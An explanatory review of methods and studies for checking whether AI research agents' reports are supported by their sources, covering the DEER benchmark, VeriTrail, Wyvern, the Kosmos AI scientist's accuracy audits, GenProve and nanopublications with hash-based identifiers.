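| The council cut the fare from $3 to $2 on 1 March. | Council minutes | A | Minutes | Supported |
| Mean nightly boardings rose from 400 in February to 480 in April. | Counter log | A | Log | Supported |
| That is a rise of 20%. | None | B | Log | Supported |
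| The fare cut caused the rise. | None | B | Minutes and log | Not supported |
| Passengers also feel safer. | None | F | Nothing | Not checked |
| This section has reviewed the fare cut and its effects. | None | D | Nothing | Not checked |

DEER's "claim factuality" is the share of type A, B and C claims that the sources support, here 3/4, or 75%. But the model could reasonably put the causal claim in type F, since no source makes that connection. Claim factuality would then rise to 3/3, or 100%. A second measure, evidence coverage, is the share of all claims that are type A, B or C, and it would fall from 4/6 to 3/6. However, the last sentence also lowers evidence coverage, even though it is harmless and needs no source.

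The published instructions give the model one web page at a time, so a sound claim that combines the minutes with the log could fail the check against each.

DEER converts these and other measures to a scale from 0 to 10 and averages them into two scores. Information integrity covers whether sources support the claims, how reliable the sources are and how evenly the report draws on them. Information sufficiency covers evidence coverage and the number of claims, citations and references. A report needs 37 supporting references for full marks on references, and summaries and common knowledge add to its number of claims, so padding a report could raise its sufficiency score.

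### What the systems scored

The table gives some of DEER's results, scored out of 10. "Analysis" is the grade for calculations and reasoning. The overall score is the mean of seven grades, and the table shows three of them.

| System | Analysis | Integrity | Sufficiency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research, August 2025 | 5.33 | 6.97 | 6.89 | 6.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 5.56 | 5.90 | 7.61 | 6.42 |
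| Qwen3-235B deep research | 4.80 | 6.44 | 7.90 | 6.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 deep research | 5.31 | 5.96 | 5.66 | 5.98 |
| WebThinker | 4.74 | 6.09 | 6.38 | 5.98 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and web search | 6.05 | 5.57 | 6.17 | 6.62 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning only | 6.21 | 2.11 | 4.16 | 5.89 |

Better sourcing didn't come with better reasoning. GPT-5.2 without web search had the best analysis grade of all 16 set-ups, although its integrity score was very low. GPT-5.2 also graded the analysis, so its lead may partly reflect bias towards its own output. But Qwen, Gemini and Claude also got lower analysis grades when they searched the web than when they only reasoned. Han and colleagues suggest that a large amount of outside information can make the argument less clear.

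### How well DEER agrees with experts

Han and colleagues compared the grades for argument and style with experts' ratings of 45 reports. The grades from five judge models had an average correlation of 0.73 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.81 between the two experts who rated each report. These figures are rough because they average correlations from 15 topics, each with only three reports. The comparison also didn't test the claim checker.

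The evidence for the claim checker is weaker. Two people checked 100 claims against their sources and found 82 supported and 5 unsupported, leaving 87 for testing the software. With the settings DEER uses, it judged 77% of them correctly. Answering "supported" every time would have scored 94%. The checker made 20 mistakes, at most five of them on unsupported claims, so it failed to recognise at least 15 of the 82 supported ones. DEER's integrity scores may therefore be too low.

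The researchers also created false test claims by negating supported ones or changing their numbers. The checker was right 88.5% of the time on a set that included these. This result is more reassuring, but a changed number is much easier to catch than a slightly overstated conclusion.

On 131 claims of types B and C, 71% of the citations that back-tracking recovered were correct, only slightly more than the 68% from a simple rule that takes every citation within a window of five sentences. Back-tracking found 74% of the correct citations, while the simple rule found 80%. Han and colleagues estimate that back-tracking lets them check about 91% of the claims that rest on a source, up from 62.5%. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the test left out claims that the model had already assigned to the wrong type.

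### Working links, relevant pages and supported facts

Onweller and colleagues, whose study of 14 models appeared in the first section, treat uncited sentences more crudely, applying a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier uncited sentence in the passage. They count a sentence as unsupported if the cited page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain. The table gives the results for six of the models.

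| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4 did worse here than GPT-5.2, and the newer version of Opus did worse than the older one. All the models ran inside the researchers' own agent, so these scores don't measure the companies' deep research products. The rule for uncited sentences may also lower the scores in the last column, because when a paragraph ends with a citation for one figure, the writer's own comments earlier in the paragraph count as claims about the cited page.

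Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times an agent could use its search tools. With a limit of 2 uses, the linked pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited statements and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, support fell to 17% and 58%, although nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. That is plausible, but an agent that has read more pages probably also writes more sentences that combine them, and checking those sentences against a single page would tend to reject them.

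### At which stage the errors arise

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) audited the visible record of each agent's repeated planning, searching and summarising, because checking only the finished report doesn't show how an unsupported claim got there. They split the user's request into separate requirements, the plans into single actions, and the summaries and final report into atomic claims.

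A checker compares each claim in the report with the pages it cites. If those pages don't support the claim, the checker looks through everything else the agent retrieved. The claim counts as misattributed if another page supports it and as fabricated if none does. The distinction is useful because a misattributed claim may only need a different link. The checker also looks for requirements that the agent never addressed, actions that depart from the request, and actions based on an earlier fabrication.

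| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglected requirements | Actions off the request | Actions based on an earlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
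| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

The agents erred mainly when they summarised their findings, fabricating or misattributing 22 to 32% of claims, and when their plans overlooked part of the request. They seldom planned a step that was wrong in itself. An audit of only the report's claims would probably miss an overlooked requirement, as with omissions from medical notes.

These rates are higher than a typical user would see. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of their 100 questions because two other agents had made many errors on them, and altered the other 25 to have no answer. People also checked about 8,800 claims, actions and requirements from 20 other runs, but the researchers used those labels to improve the checker, so the labels aren't an independent test of the final version.

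Early errors may do the most damage. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that later errors seemed to build on came in the first third of the agent's work. Some of this is expected, since more steps follow an early error and could repeat it. The links between errors are also partly guesswork, because the software looks for claims that imply one another and can't determine whether the agent derived one from the other.

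*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines the writing stage more closely in systems where several agents share the work. Its annotators compare a sentence in the report with the plan, short research notes and list of sources that the writing agent received. They don't need to open the sources, so a sentence that faithfully repeats a mistaken note would pass, and the mistake would be the fault of the agent that wrote the note.

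### VeriTrail: tracing a claim back to its source

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a way to find such a mistake automatically when all the intermediate texts are available. The method treats the process as a graph, with arrows leading to each text from the texts the model used to write it, and works backwards from the final text.

Suppose an AI system turns the night bus's counter log into a research note, the note into a section summary, and the summary into a report. The report claims that boardings rose by 20% on all night lines.

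| Step back | What the text contains | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Section summary | "Night-line boardings rose by 20%." | Supported |
| Research note | "Boardings on one night bus rose by 20%." | Not supported |
| Counter log | Figures for one bus | Not supported |

The summary is the last text that supports the claim, so VeriTrail would flag the writing of the summary as the likely point of error. At each step, a model selects relevant sentences by number, and the software discards any number that doesn't exist. This prevents the model from inventing quoted evidence, but its verdict on that evidence can still be wrong.

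VeriTrail can also combine evidence from several texts. One of the paper's examples is the claim that a company bought two startups in 2020 as part of an expansion into healthcare. Two notes each mention one purchase and a third describes the strategy, so only the three together support the claim. DEER's checker could struggle with a claim like this.

The researchers tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. The user decides how many failed verdicts in a row end the search. When it stopped after one, VeriTrail caught 87% of the unsupported claims about books and 90% of those about news, but 44% and 55% of its flags were correct. When it stopped after three, 76% and 85% of its flags were correct, but it caught 71% and 56% of the unsupported claims. GPT-4.1 Mini, given the full book or as many of the articles as would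 fit, caught 18% of the unsupported claims about books and 29% of those about news.

These results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and from fixed collections of documents, so they don't show how well VeriTrail would work on open-web research. They also measure its verdicts, not how often it identifies the right stage. Its biggest practical limitation is that it needs every intermediate text, which companies often don't show to users.

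### Wyvern: revising or deleting what fails

Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues (2026), in *Wyvern*, check claims before the reader sees the report. Their system writes illustrated technical reports from web sources, then splits each paragraph into atomic claims. A model compares each claim with summaries of all the sources cited in that paragraph. If the summaries don't seem to support it, the model reads the full sources before deciding. Another model then rewrites unsupported claims that are merely imprecise and removes the other unsupported ones, and a final model adjusts the headings to fit.

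This order saves time, but a claim that matches a summary skips the full-text check, so an error in the summary can end up in the report.

Motetti and colleagues report that Wyvern's citation recall (the share of claims that the citations support) was up to 2.3 times that of three other systems, and its citation precision (the share of citations that support a claim) was up to 1.6 times theirs. Readers judged Wyvern's reports more useful in 63 to 100% of comparisons, depending on the system compared. Wyvern also searches and illustrates differently from those systems, so these comparisons don't show how much the revision step contributes.

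Deleting a claim can weaken arguments that depend on it. Suppose one section of the night bus report cites a survey for the claim that most new passengers chose the bus because of the lower fare, and a later section recommends cheaper fares on every line. If the survey doesn't support the claim, Wyvern should remove it. But its revising model is given only the section it is revising, so the recommendation could stay in the report without its main reason. Wyvern would also check the later section, but it might miss the problem because a recommendation may contain nothing that a source could support or contradict.

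Deletion could also remove a caveat. If the report included an unsourced caveat that the metro closure might explain the rise, Wyvern might delete it and leave the accurate figures for fares and boardings. The report's factual precision would go up, but the council would lose the best reason to doubt the conclusion. A safer system would need to track which other claims depend on a deleted one, a problem that a later section covers. Searching for a source would be better than deleting a caveat like this.

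### When the source itself is wrong

None of these checks stops a report from repeating a source's mistake. Suppose a local blogger writes, without any data, that the fare cut filled the night bus. If the agent cites this post for its causal claim, the claim becomes type A in DEER, the post supports it, and claim factuality rises from 75% to 100%, even though the evidence for the claim is no better than before.

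DEER does use a model to judge whether each site is trustworthy, and a personal blog would lower the reliability measure. But this measure is a separate part of the integrity score and doesn't change the verdict on the claim. The model judges each site as a whole, so a mistake in official statistics would probably pass. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, concludes that no current benchmark audits the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the source's reliability. DEER covers more of that chain than most benchmarks, but doesn't establish whether a source is right.

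Agents may be especially likely to repeat a mistake that many sites have copied. Zhan and colleagues grouped retrieved passages by meaning and compared groups that were similarly relevant to the question. The agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. Part of this gap may come from the method, which counts a group as used if the agent used any passage in it, so a large group is more likely to count. But if agents do prefer information that many passages repeat, an agent could find the one page that reports the metro closure and still leave it out.

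## Kosmos: a research report in which every statement has a citation

Kosmos is an "AI scientist", a system meant to do research with little human help. In November 2025, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) announced it in *Kosmos* for Edison Scientific, a commercial spinout of the research organisation FutureHouse. Deep research agents mostly report what other people have published, but Kosmos also analyses data, so its reports cite computer code as well as papers. Its developers measured accuracy separately for statements based on data, statements based on papers and statements that combine findings, which gives some evidence on whether errors arise when claims are joined.

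### From a dataset to a report

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective, and the system then works in cycles (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). In each cycle, it runs up to ten tasks, using some agents to analyse the data and others to search the literature. It adds summaries of their results to a shared record, which the developers call a world model, and uses the record to plan the next cycle. A run lasts up to 12 hours and on average involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

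At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports. Each statement, including each conclusion, cites either a paper or a Jupyter notebook, a file that holds code and its output. If Kosmos had written the night bus report, C4 (the claim that the fare cut caused the rise) would also have a citation, even if no single notebook or paper contained that inference.

### Following a statement to its notebook

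In one run, Kosmos analysed eight maps of neurons and their connections, from animals including worms, mice and humans. Its report claims "robust power-law scaling in seven of eight datasets" between the number of synapses (connections) on a neuron, S, and the total length of the neuron's branches, L. A power law has the form

S = aL^b, or equivalently log S = log a + b log L

so the logarithms of the two measurements should fall roughly on a straight line. The statement cites a notebook labelled r9, which contains the analysis. A reader can open it to look for the dataset that didn't fit and for what Kosmos counted as "robust", and anyone with the data can run the code again.

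The researchers who had already studied these data reported that the relationship holds in all eight datasets. Mitchener and colleagues treat the two findings as matching. The difference may be due to method, but a reader who checks only the citation won't know that the findings differ.

Another statement is harder to check. The report cites notebook r3 for the claim that log-normal distributions lead to a certain kind of scaling as neural networks form. In that notebook, Kosmos compared several mathematical curves and found that a log-normal curve best described how synapse counts vary between neurons. This can support the claim about the distribution's shape, but fitting a curve to synapse counts doesn't show what that shape leads to during development.

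A cited claim can also combine true statements incorrectly. In a study of scarring in the heart, Kosmos generated the hypothesis that a genetic variant disrupts the site where a small molecule called miR-222 attaches to the genetic message for the protein SOD2. The variant is in the relevant part of the message, and earlier research had shown that miR-222 attaches somewhere in that part. But when the researchers checked, the variant's position didn't overlap with any predicted miR-222 site in current databases. Like every other claim from the data, this one had a citation to a notebook, in this case r41.

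### How accurate were the statements?

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to mark each one "supported" or "refuted". The researchers let the experts read the report for context but told them not to open its citations or use them as evidence, so the experts had to check the statements in other ways.

| Kind of statement | How the expert checked it | Accurate | Reconstructed count | 95% interval |
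|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis independently | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74–92% |
| Literature | Searched for relevant papers | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | Judged whether it followed from the report | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36–77% |
| All | | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71–86% |

A synthesis statement interprets or combines findings and doesn't simply restate one of them. C4 would be an example.

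The counts in the table are reconstructed, because the paper gives only the percentages and the total of 102 statements. The smallest groups that could produce the three percentages have 55, 28 and 19 statements. These already add up to 102, so no other group sizes fit. The reconstructed counts of accurate statements add up to 81, and 81/102 matches the published 79.4%.

The intervals, also calculated from these counts, show roughly which true accuracies are compatible with the results. The interval for synthesis statements is very wide because there were only 19 of them. If all kinds of statement were equally accurate, a gap at least this large between synthesis statements and the rest would arise only about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Both calculations treat the statements as independent, but several came from the same report and may share mistakes, so the real uncertainty is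 larger.

### Errors in joining the claims

The lower score for synthesis statements suggests that Kosmos often drew conclusions that its findings didn't justify. The experts had to assume that the findings they received as context were correct and judge only whether the conclusion was a reasonable inference, so a mistake in an earlier analysis couldn't by itself make a synthesis statement fail.

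The paper gives two examples from an experiment in which researchers activated certain neurons in mice. They let one group cool down and kept another warm. Two chemicals rose and fell together only in the mice that cooled down. Kosmos concluded that this pattern depended on temperature and not just on the activated neurons. The expert accepted this because both groups had activated neurons and differed mainly in temperature.

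In the other example, a type of fat made up 31.0% of certain membrane molecules in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the warm ones. Kosmos concluded that the change was an adaptation to cold that could help preserve the membranes. The expert rejected this because the difference was small and might not matter biologically. The untreated mice were also in between, at 30.6%, and didn't differ significantly from either group.

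Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and their evaluators noted that it makes overly strong claims. That fits the fat example. A similar problem appeared in the tests of true statements that combine into a false account, where a checker could confirm every statement without noticing that the account was false.

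However, a conclusion marked "refuted" could still be true. The expert who rejected the conclusion about fats added that further data could support it, so the 57.9% is better read as the share of conclusions that the report justified. Judging an interpretation also leaves more room for opinion than repeating a calculation, and the paper gives no figure for how often two experts would agree.

In a real report, a conclusion could be wrong because of errors in the findings as well as in the inference. Suppose a conclusion rests on two data-analysis statements, each with an 85.5% chance of being right, and an inference with a 57.9% chance of being sound. If all errors are independent, the chance that both findings and the inference are sound is 0.855 × 0.855 × 0.579, or about 42%. This is only an illustration, but it shows why an overall accuracy of 79.4% could mislead a reader who mainly wants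 to know whether to trust the conclusion.

### What the accuracy study leaves open

The developers chose the three reports themselves and describe them as representative. Reports on other subjects could have very different error rates. The developers also reviewed every statement that an expert had marked "unsure". If a statement was unclear or lacked information, they clarified it and asked the expert to decide. This is reasonable for judging what Kosmos meant, but an ordinary reader would have only the original wording.

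The study also didn't measure whether the citations support the statements. A statement could be accurate but cite the wrong notebook, or it could repeat a mistake from the notebook it cites. For example, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between a type of fat and a chemical in the warm mice. An expert who repeated the analysis found only a weak correlation that could easily be due to chance, and thought Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice. The notebook presumably shows the same strong correlation, so a reader would have to examine the code or repeat the analysis to catch the mistake.

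The developers also didn't test whether the links help readers. Such a test would compare readers with and without the links on how many errors they find and how long they take. On average, each discovery that Kosmos writes up contains 25 claims based on eight or nine agent runs. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of those claims would be wrong. The links should make a suspicious claim easier to investigate, but they don't show which claims are wrong. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that finding the valuable discoveries takes experts a lot of time.

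### An independent audit in radiation biology

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three hypotheses Kosmos generated about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They rebuilt each analysis and compared the genes Kosmos chose with thousands of randomly chosen genes or groups of genes. This check is useful because many genes can appear to predict an outcome by chance. The second hypothesis made claims about two genes, so the table lists them separately.

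| What Kosmos proposed | Data | Result | Random choices that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cells with more active DNA-damage genes respond more strongly through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% | Refuted |
| 2a. Activity of the gene OGT predicts how far radiation suppresses a group of genes | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
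| 2b. Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation activates another group | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
| 3. A 12-gene score predicts the return of prostate cancer after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance of 0.613 | 1.7% | Ambiguous |

Splitting the second hypothesis was helpful, since a single verdict would have hidden that one half held up and the other didn't.

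In the third hypothesis, concordance is the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher risk score relapses first. Guessing would give 0.5, so 0.613 is modest. It was higher than the concordance of nearly all the random scores, but about 37% of those scores had at least as large an estimated effect on the risk of relapse. Nusrat and Nusrat therefore think the risk score may reflect something many genes have in common, such as how fast the tumour cells divide.

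"Refuted" is too strong for the first hypothesis. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match or reversal would occur by chance 2 times in 24, about 8% of the time. The correlation was in the wrong direction for Kosmos's hypothesis, but four cell lines are too few to settle the question. A careful report would have made this clear.

The evidence for CDO1 also looks weaker than it first appears. Of 10,000 random genes, 39 had a correlation at least as strong. That would be impressive if Kosmos had picked CDO1 before seeing the data, but it is to be expected if Kosmos searched the data for genes with strong correlations. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same datasets as Kosmos and that new data would make a better test.

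The audit covered only three hypotheses from one field, so it can't establish a general success rate for Kosmos. It does show that a plausible explanation can rest on very weak evidence, and that discovering this may take a new statistical analysis even when the original code is available.

### GenProve: labelling the inferences

Kosmos uses the same kind of citation for a measurement and for an interpretation of it. A label could tell readers which statements need more thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to add such labels as it writes. After each sentence of an answer, the model lists the source sentences behind it and labels each link as one of three types:

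- **Quotation:** the answer copies the source or stays very close to its wording.
- **Compression:** the answer condenses one or more source sentences.
- **Inference:** the answer draws a conclusion that the source implies but doesn't state.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on answers that GPT-4o had labelled and people had checked. They then rewarded it for matching both the wording and the links of reference answers. When they rewarded it only for matching the links, the links improved but the answers got worse, so good citations don't guarantee a good answer.

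Three annotators rated answers to 200 questions from 0 to 5. The table shows five of the 15 models.

| Model | Answer quality | Quotation links | Compression links | Inference links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 4.29 | 4.16 | 2.57 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 4.03 | 3.36 | 0.82 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5 | 4.24 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 0.63 |
| GLM-4.5 | 4.15 | 3.59 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 3.95 | 1.28 | 0.16 |

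Inference links got the lowest rating for nine of the 15 models, and compression links for the other six. Wei and colleagues call this a "reasoning gap". It seems to match the low score for Kosmos's synthesis statements, although the two studies measured different things. The experts who judged Kosmos asked whether a conclusion followed from the findings. The GenProve annotators asked whether the model had cited the right sentences and chosen the right label, and they gave a zero whenever the model's answer lacked a type of link that was in the reference answer. A model could therefore draw a sound inference and cite the right evidence, but still get a zero for labelling the link "compression".

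The high ratings for answer quality suggest that labelling was a large part of the problem. Readers still can't rely on the label to identify inferences, because it is often missing from them. Wei and colleagues also caution that a model may leave out evidence against its answer.

### Newer AI scientists

The 2025 accuracy figures are for an older version of Kosmos, which sent each task to a specialised agent. Edison Scientific now calls that version "Legacy Kosmos". In 2026, the company moved to models that write the code they need instead of relying on hand-built tools. This could reduce mistakes in the analyses but wouldn't necessarily make the conclusions more cautious.

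*Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes a similar system from Google that checks its claims before producing the final paper. It attaches each factual claim to a particular piece of evidence, such as a paper or a results file, and a verifier compares the two. If a claim goes further than its evidence, the system rewrites it more cautiously, which seems safer than deleting it, as Wyvern sometimes does.

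Science One's developers audited 75 papers written by Science One and four other AI systems. All of Science One's references existed, while up to 21% of another system's were made up. Science One's reported scores also matched the results when the auditors reran its code. Some of the other systems' papers described sophisticated algorithms when the code contained only a simple rule.

These tests are useful, and software can do much of the checking. The audit covered only references, scores, whether the code really solved the task, and whether the description of the method matched the code. It had no separate test of whether a paper's conclusions followed from its results, which is where Kosmos did worst.

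## Nanopublications: scientific claims published one at a time

Science One links each claim to its evidence, but the claims still appear inside a paper. A nanopublication is a single claim published separately, in a form that software can read, with a record of where the claim came from and who published it. Other researchers can cite, dispute or reuse that claim on its own.

The metadata organisation Dublin Core credits the idea of nanopublications to Barend Mons and Jan Velterop and dates it to around 2009. Groth, Gibson and Velterop (2010) set out a format for them in *The anatomy of a nanopublication*. They thought important statements were getting harder to find as the literature grew. The same statement also appears in many places, which makes it hard to tell who made it and how good it is.

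### One nanopublication, written out

Nanopublications use RDF (Resource Description Framework), a standard way of writing statements for computers. Each statement is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "mosquitoes – transmit – malaria". Each part is usually a web address that stands for one defined thing, so software can combine two databases that use the same address for malaria.

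The triples in a nanopublication form four groups. The assertion is the claim, the provenance describes where the claim came from, and the publication information describes who or what created the nanopublication. The head links these three groups. *Nanopublications* (Kuhn, Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues, 2018) gives an example about a woodpecker's diet. The table shows the example's main contents in plain words.

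| Part | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | This nanopublication | has | the assertion, provenance and publication information below |
| Assertion | Organism 1 | has the label | *Picoides villosus*, a woodpecker |
| Assertion | Organism 1 | ate | Organism 2 |
| Assertion | Organism 2 | belongs to | *Ips*, a genus of bark beetles |
| Assertion | The meal | happened in | conifer woodland |
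| Assertion | The meal | happened on | 1 December 1962 |
| Provenance | The assertion | comes from | a study in a 1985 paper |
| Publication information | This nanopublication | has as its creator | a software tool |
| Publication information | This nanopublication | draws on | a bird-diet database from 2017 |

This separates the meal, the study and the database, so a reader who doubts the claim can see where a mistake could have been made. But the provenance points to a whole paper, so the reader still has to find the passage about beetles.

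The claim about the night bus's boardings (C2) would fit this format well. So would C4, since "the fare cut – caused – the rise in boardings" is a well-formed triple. C4's provenance could point to C1 and C3, which would show where the inference came from but not whether it was sound.

### Trusty URIs: making changes visible

A claim is safe to cite only if nobody can change it unnoticed. In *Trusty URIs*, Kuhn and Dumontier (2014) propose including a hash, a code calculated from a nanopublication's content, in its URI (its identifier, usually a web address). If even one character of the content changes, the content no longer matches the hash in the URI.

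A nanopublication contains its own address, so the code has to appear inside the content from which software calculates it. Kuhn and Dumontier get around this as follows:

1. The software leaves a blank wherever the code will go.
2. It sorts the triples and writes them out in a standard way, so that the same content gets the same code in any file format.
3. It calculates the hash.
4. It fills the blanks with the hash and two characters that identify the method.

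To check a copy, the software blanks out the code, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the original code. If someone changed 480 boardings to 580 in a nanopublication of C2, the codes would no longer match. Nanopublications can cite one another by these addresses, so the software can also check everything that a nanopublication cites, and everything cited there.

Kuhn and Dumontier tested whether software could detect altered nanopublication files. They used 156,026 nanopublications in three file formats and made a copy of each file with one random byte changed. The software accepted every intact file and rejected nearly all the altered ones. In one format, one program accepted 0.83% of the altered files and another accepted 0.12%. In all of these, the change was in the file's opening lines, not in the claim or its provenance.

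A matching code shows only that the content is unchanged, not that the claim is true. A publisher could also change a claim, give it a new address and pretend the claim had always read that way. Others could disprove this only if someone had already cited or kept the old address.

### Claims that don't fit into triples

Many scientific claims are harder to write as triples than the claim that a woodpecker ate a beetle. *Underspecified Scientific Claims in Nanopublications* (Kuhn and Krauthammer, 2012) argues that existing vocabularies often can't express claims that are deliberately vague, concern possibility or time, or contain new ideas. One example is the claim that people with a certain sleep disorder have a "substantial" risk of neurodegenerative disease. A triple would need a defined term for "substantial", which the researchers who made the claim may have left vague on purpose.

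Under one proposal, the claim is an English sentence and the formal version is optional. The sentence becomes part of a web address, so anyone can link to it, for example to record that another claim contradicts it.

Kuhn, Barbano and colleagues (2013), in *Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications*, then set four rules for these sentences, which they call AIDA:

- **Atomic:** the sentence expresses one thought that nobody could usefully split further.
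- **Independent:** it makes sense alone, without phrases such as "this effect".
- **Declarative:** it is a complete statement that could be true or false.
- **Absolute:** it leaves out how certain the claim is and how researchers discovered it.

The first two are the familiar requirements of atomicity and decontextualisation. The last is riskier, because "X probably causes Y" becomes "X causes Y". Kuhn and colleagues wanted to record the uncertainty in the provenance instead, but had no firm proposal for how. A reader who sees only the sentence could therefore mistake a tentative finding for an established one, as with the overstated claims in medical notes.

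Kuhn and colleagues tested how easily people could write AIDA sentences by asking 16 biomedical researchers to rewrite conclusions from five abstracts. The researchers wrote 163 sentences, taking about 90 seconds for each, including time spent learning the rules. Of the sentences, 70% followed the rules and were accurate, and another 4% had only small slips such as typos. A further 6% followed the rules but misrepresented the original, and 20% broke at least one rule, usually by leaving in the uncertainty or the method. These results are encouraging, but real papers would probably be harder, because Kuhn and colleagues had left out texts that needed more context and shortened some of the rest.

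They also tried to find AIDA sentences automatically in GeneRIF, a collection of short descriptions of what genes do. They used simple text rules to select 4,342 candidates from 16,865 new entries. In a sample of 250, 71% followed all the AIDA rules, but 14% contained more than one claim.

The sentences are most useful if software can link those that mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues mixed 94 sentences from the writing test with 119,088 from GeneRIF and had software group them by wording. In groups that contained a sentence from the writing test, an average of 99.2% of the other sentences came from the same original text.

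This test mainly shows that software can recognise a shared topic. For example, one text claimed that a liver function is impaired in cirrhosis patients, and that the degree of impairment doesn't depend on whether they have had a certain infection. Grouping these two claims together would count as a success, although they mean different things.

### A journal issue made of formal claims

Kuhn also kept working on ways to write claims formally. *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (Bucur, Kuhn and colleagues, 2022) reports a field study in which 18 authors published 15 "formalization papers" in a special issue of the journal *Data Science*. Each paper turned a claim from an existing article into a nanopublication, and seven of the claims came from the participants' own articles. Most were about biology or medicine. The researchers invited people with experience of RDF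 or similar technology, so the participants were much better prepared than most scientists.

The authors had to fit each claim into a pattern with five slots. These are three of the accepted claims:

| Context | Subject | Qualifier | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Mutation of the gene STX1B | frequently | co-occurs with | epilepsy |
| Biodiversity data | Licence with a non-commercial clause | generally | inhibits | data reuse |
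| Social group | Relative neocortex size | never | affects | social group size |

The pattern translates into a logical formula. Suppose the claim is that, in certain rat brain cells, a short period of oxidative stress generally affects how much of a protein called Pgp the cells make. This becomes

P(y affects the production of Pgp in x | y is a period of such stress in a cell x of this type) > 0.9

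because "generally" means in at least 90% of cases. Bucur and colleagues' summary of the original finding contains no such figure, so the formal version may be more precise than the evidence. Similarly, "never" is a much stronger claim than most studies could establish.

The reviews were also made up of nanopublications, with each comment, reply, revised version and decision recorded separately and linked to the others. These links let readers trace how a claim changed, which ordinary peer review rarely allows. Reviewers signed their comments and could mark which slot a comment was about, rate its importance from 1 to 5 and say whether the author had to act on it. In one case, a reviewer made a minor suggestion about the relation slot, and the author disagreed and explained why. Of the comments, 119 were about the formalised claims and 46 were about definitions of new terms. Bucur and colleagues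 edited the issue themselves and accepted all 15 submissions, so the study doesn't show how well this process would filter out bad claims.

Existing vocabularies often lacked the terms a claim needed, so the authors created 26 of the 44 terms in their formalised claims. One author worried that different people would formalise the same claim differently, making the results harder to combine. Bucur and colleagues reply that software can, in principle, still compare the formal meanings. That seems optimistic when so many terms are new, because someone first has to record how they relate to one another.

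The authors also needed a lot of help, including 24 information and discussion sessions over eight months. In an anonymous survey, on a scale where 5 meant very easy, they rated understanding the idea at 4.3, but filling in the pattern at only about 3 and using the overview page for submissions at 2.8. They still rated their interest in publishing such claims again at about 4 out of 5. The survey received 19 responses from 18 authors, so at least one person answered twice.

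### What people have published

By 2018, there were 10,803,231 nanopublications, according to Kuhn and colleagues. Most came from existing databases in the life sciences, covering subjects such as genes, diseases and drugs. The fifth version of DisGeNET, a database of links between genes and diseases, contributed 1,469,541, some of them from software that searches abstracts for such links. The total includes four versions of DisGeNET and 21 of another database, WikiPathways, so the number of distinct claims is probably much lower.

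An average nanopublication had 35 triples. About six of them (16%) stated the claim, and 24 described its provenance and publication. Software can store this easily, but a person would need a much simpler display.

The collection has grown slowly since then. Nanopub Registry's *How many nanopublications have been published?* reports around 11 million nanopublications in the older network in mid-2026, most of them unsigned, and roughly 80,000 signed ones in the newer network. On 19 August 2026, one server in the newer network listed 87,631 nanopublications and 694 agents, which can be people or programs (Nanopub Registry's status page). Some of these nanopublications, such as the registry's answers to frequently asked questions, are not scientific claims.

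People outside the original projects have used the format. PeerJ's *Citation sources* lists a 2024 paper that used nanopublications to share new synonyms for the names of Madagascan beetles. The format suits synonyms because each one is a short claim that needs to reach other databases.

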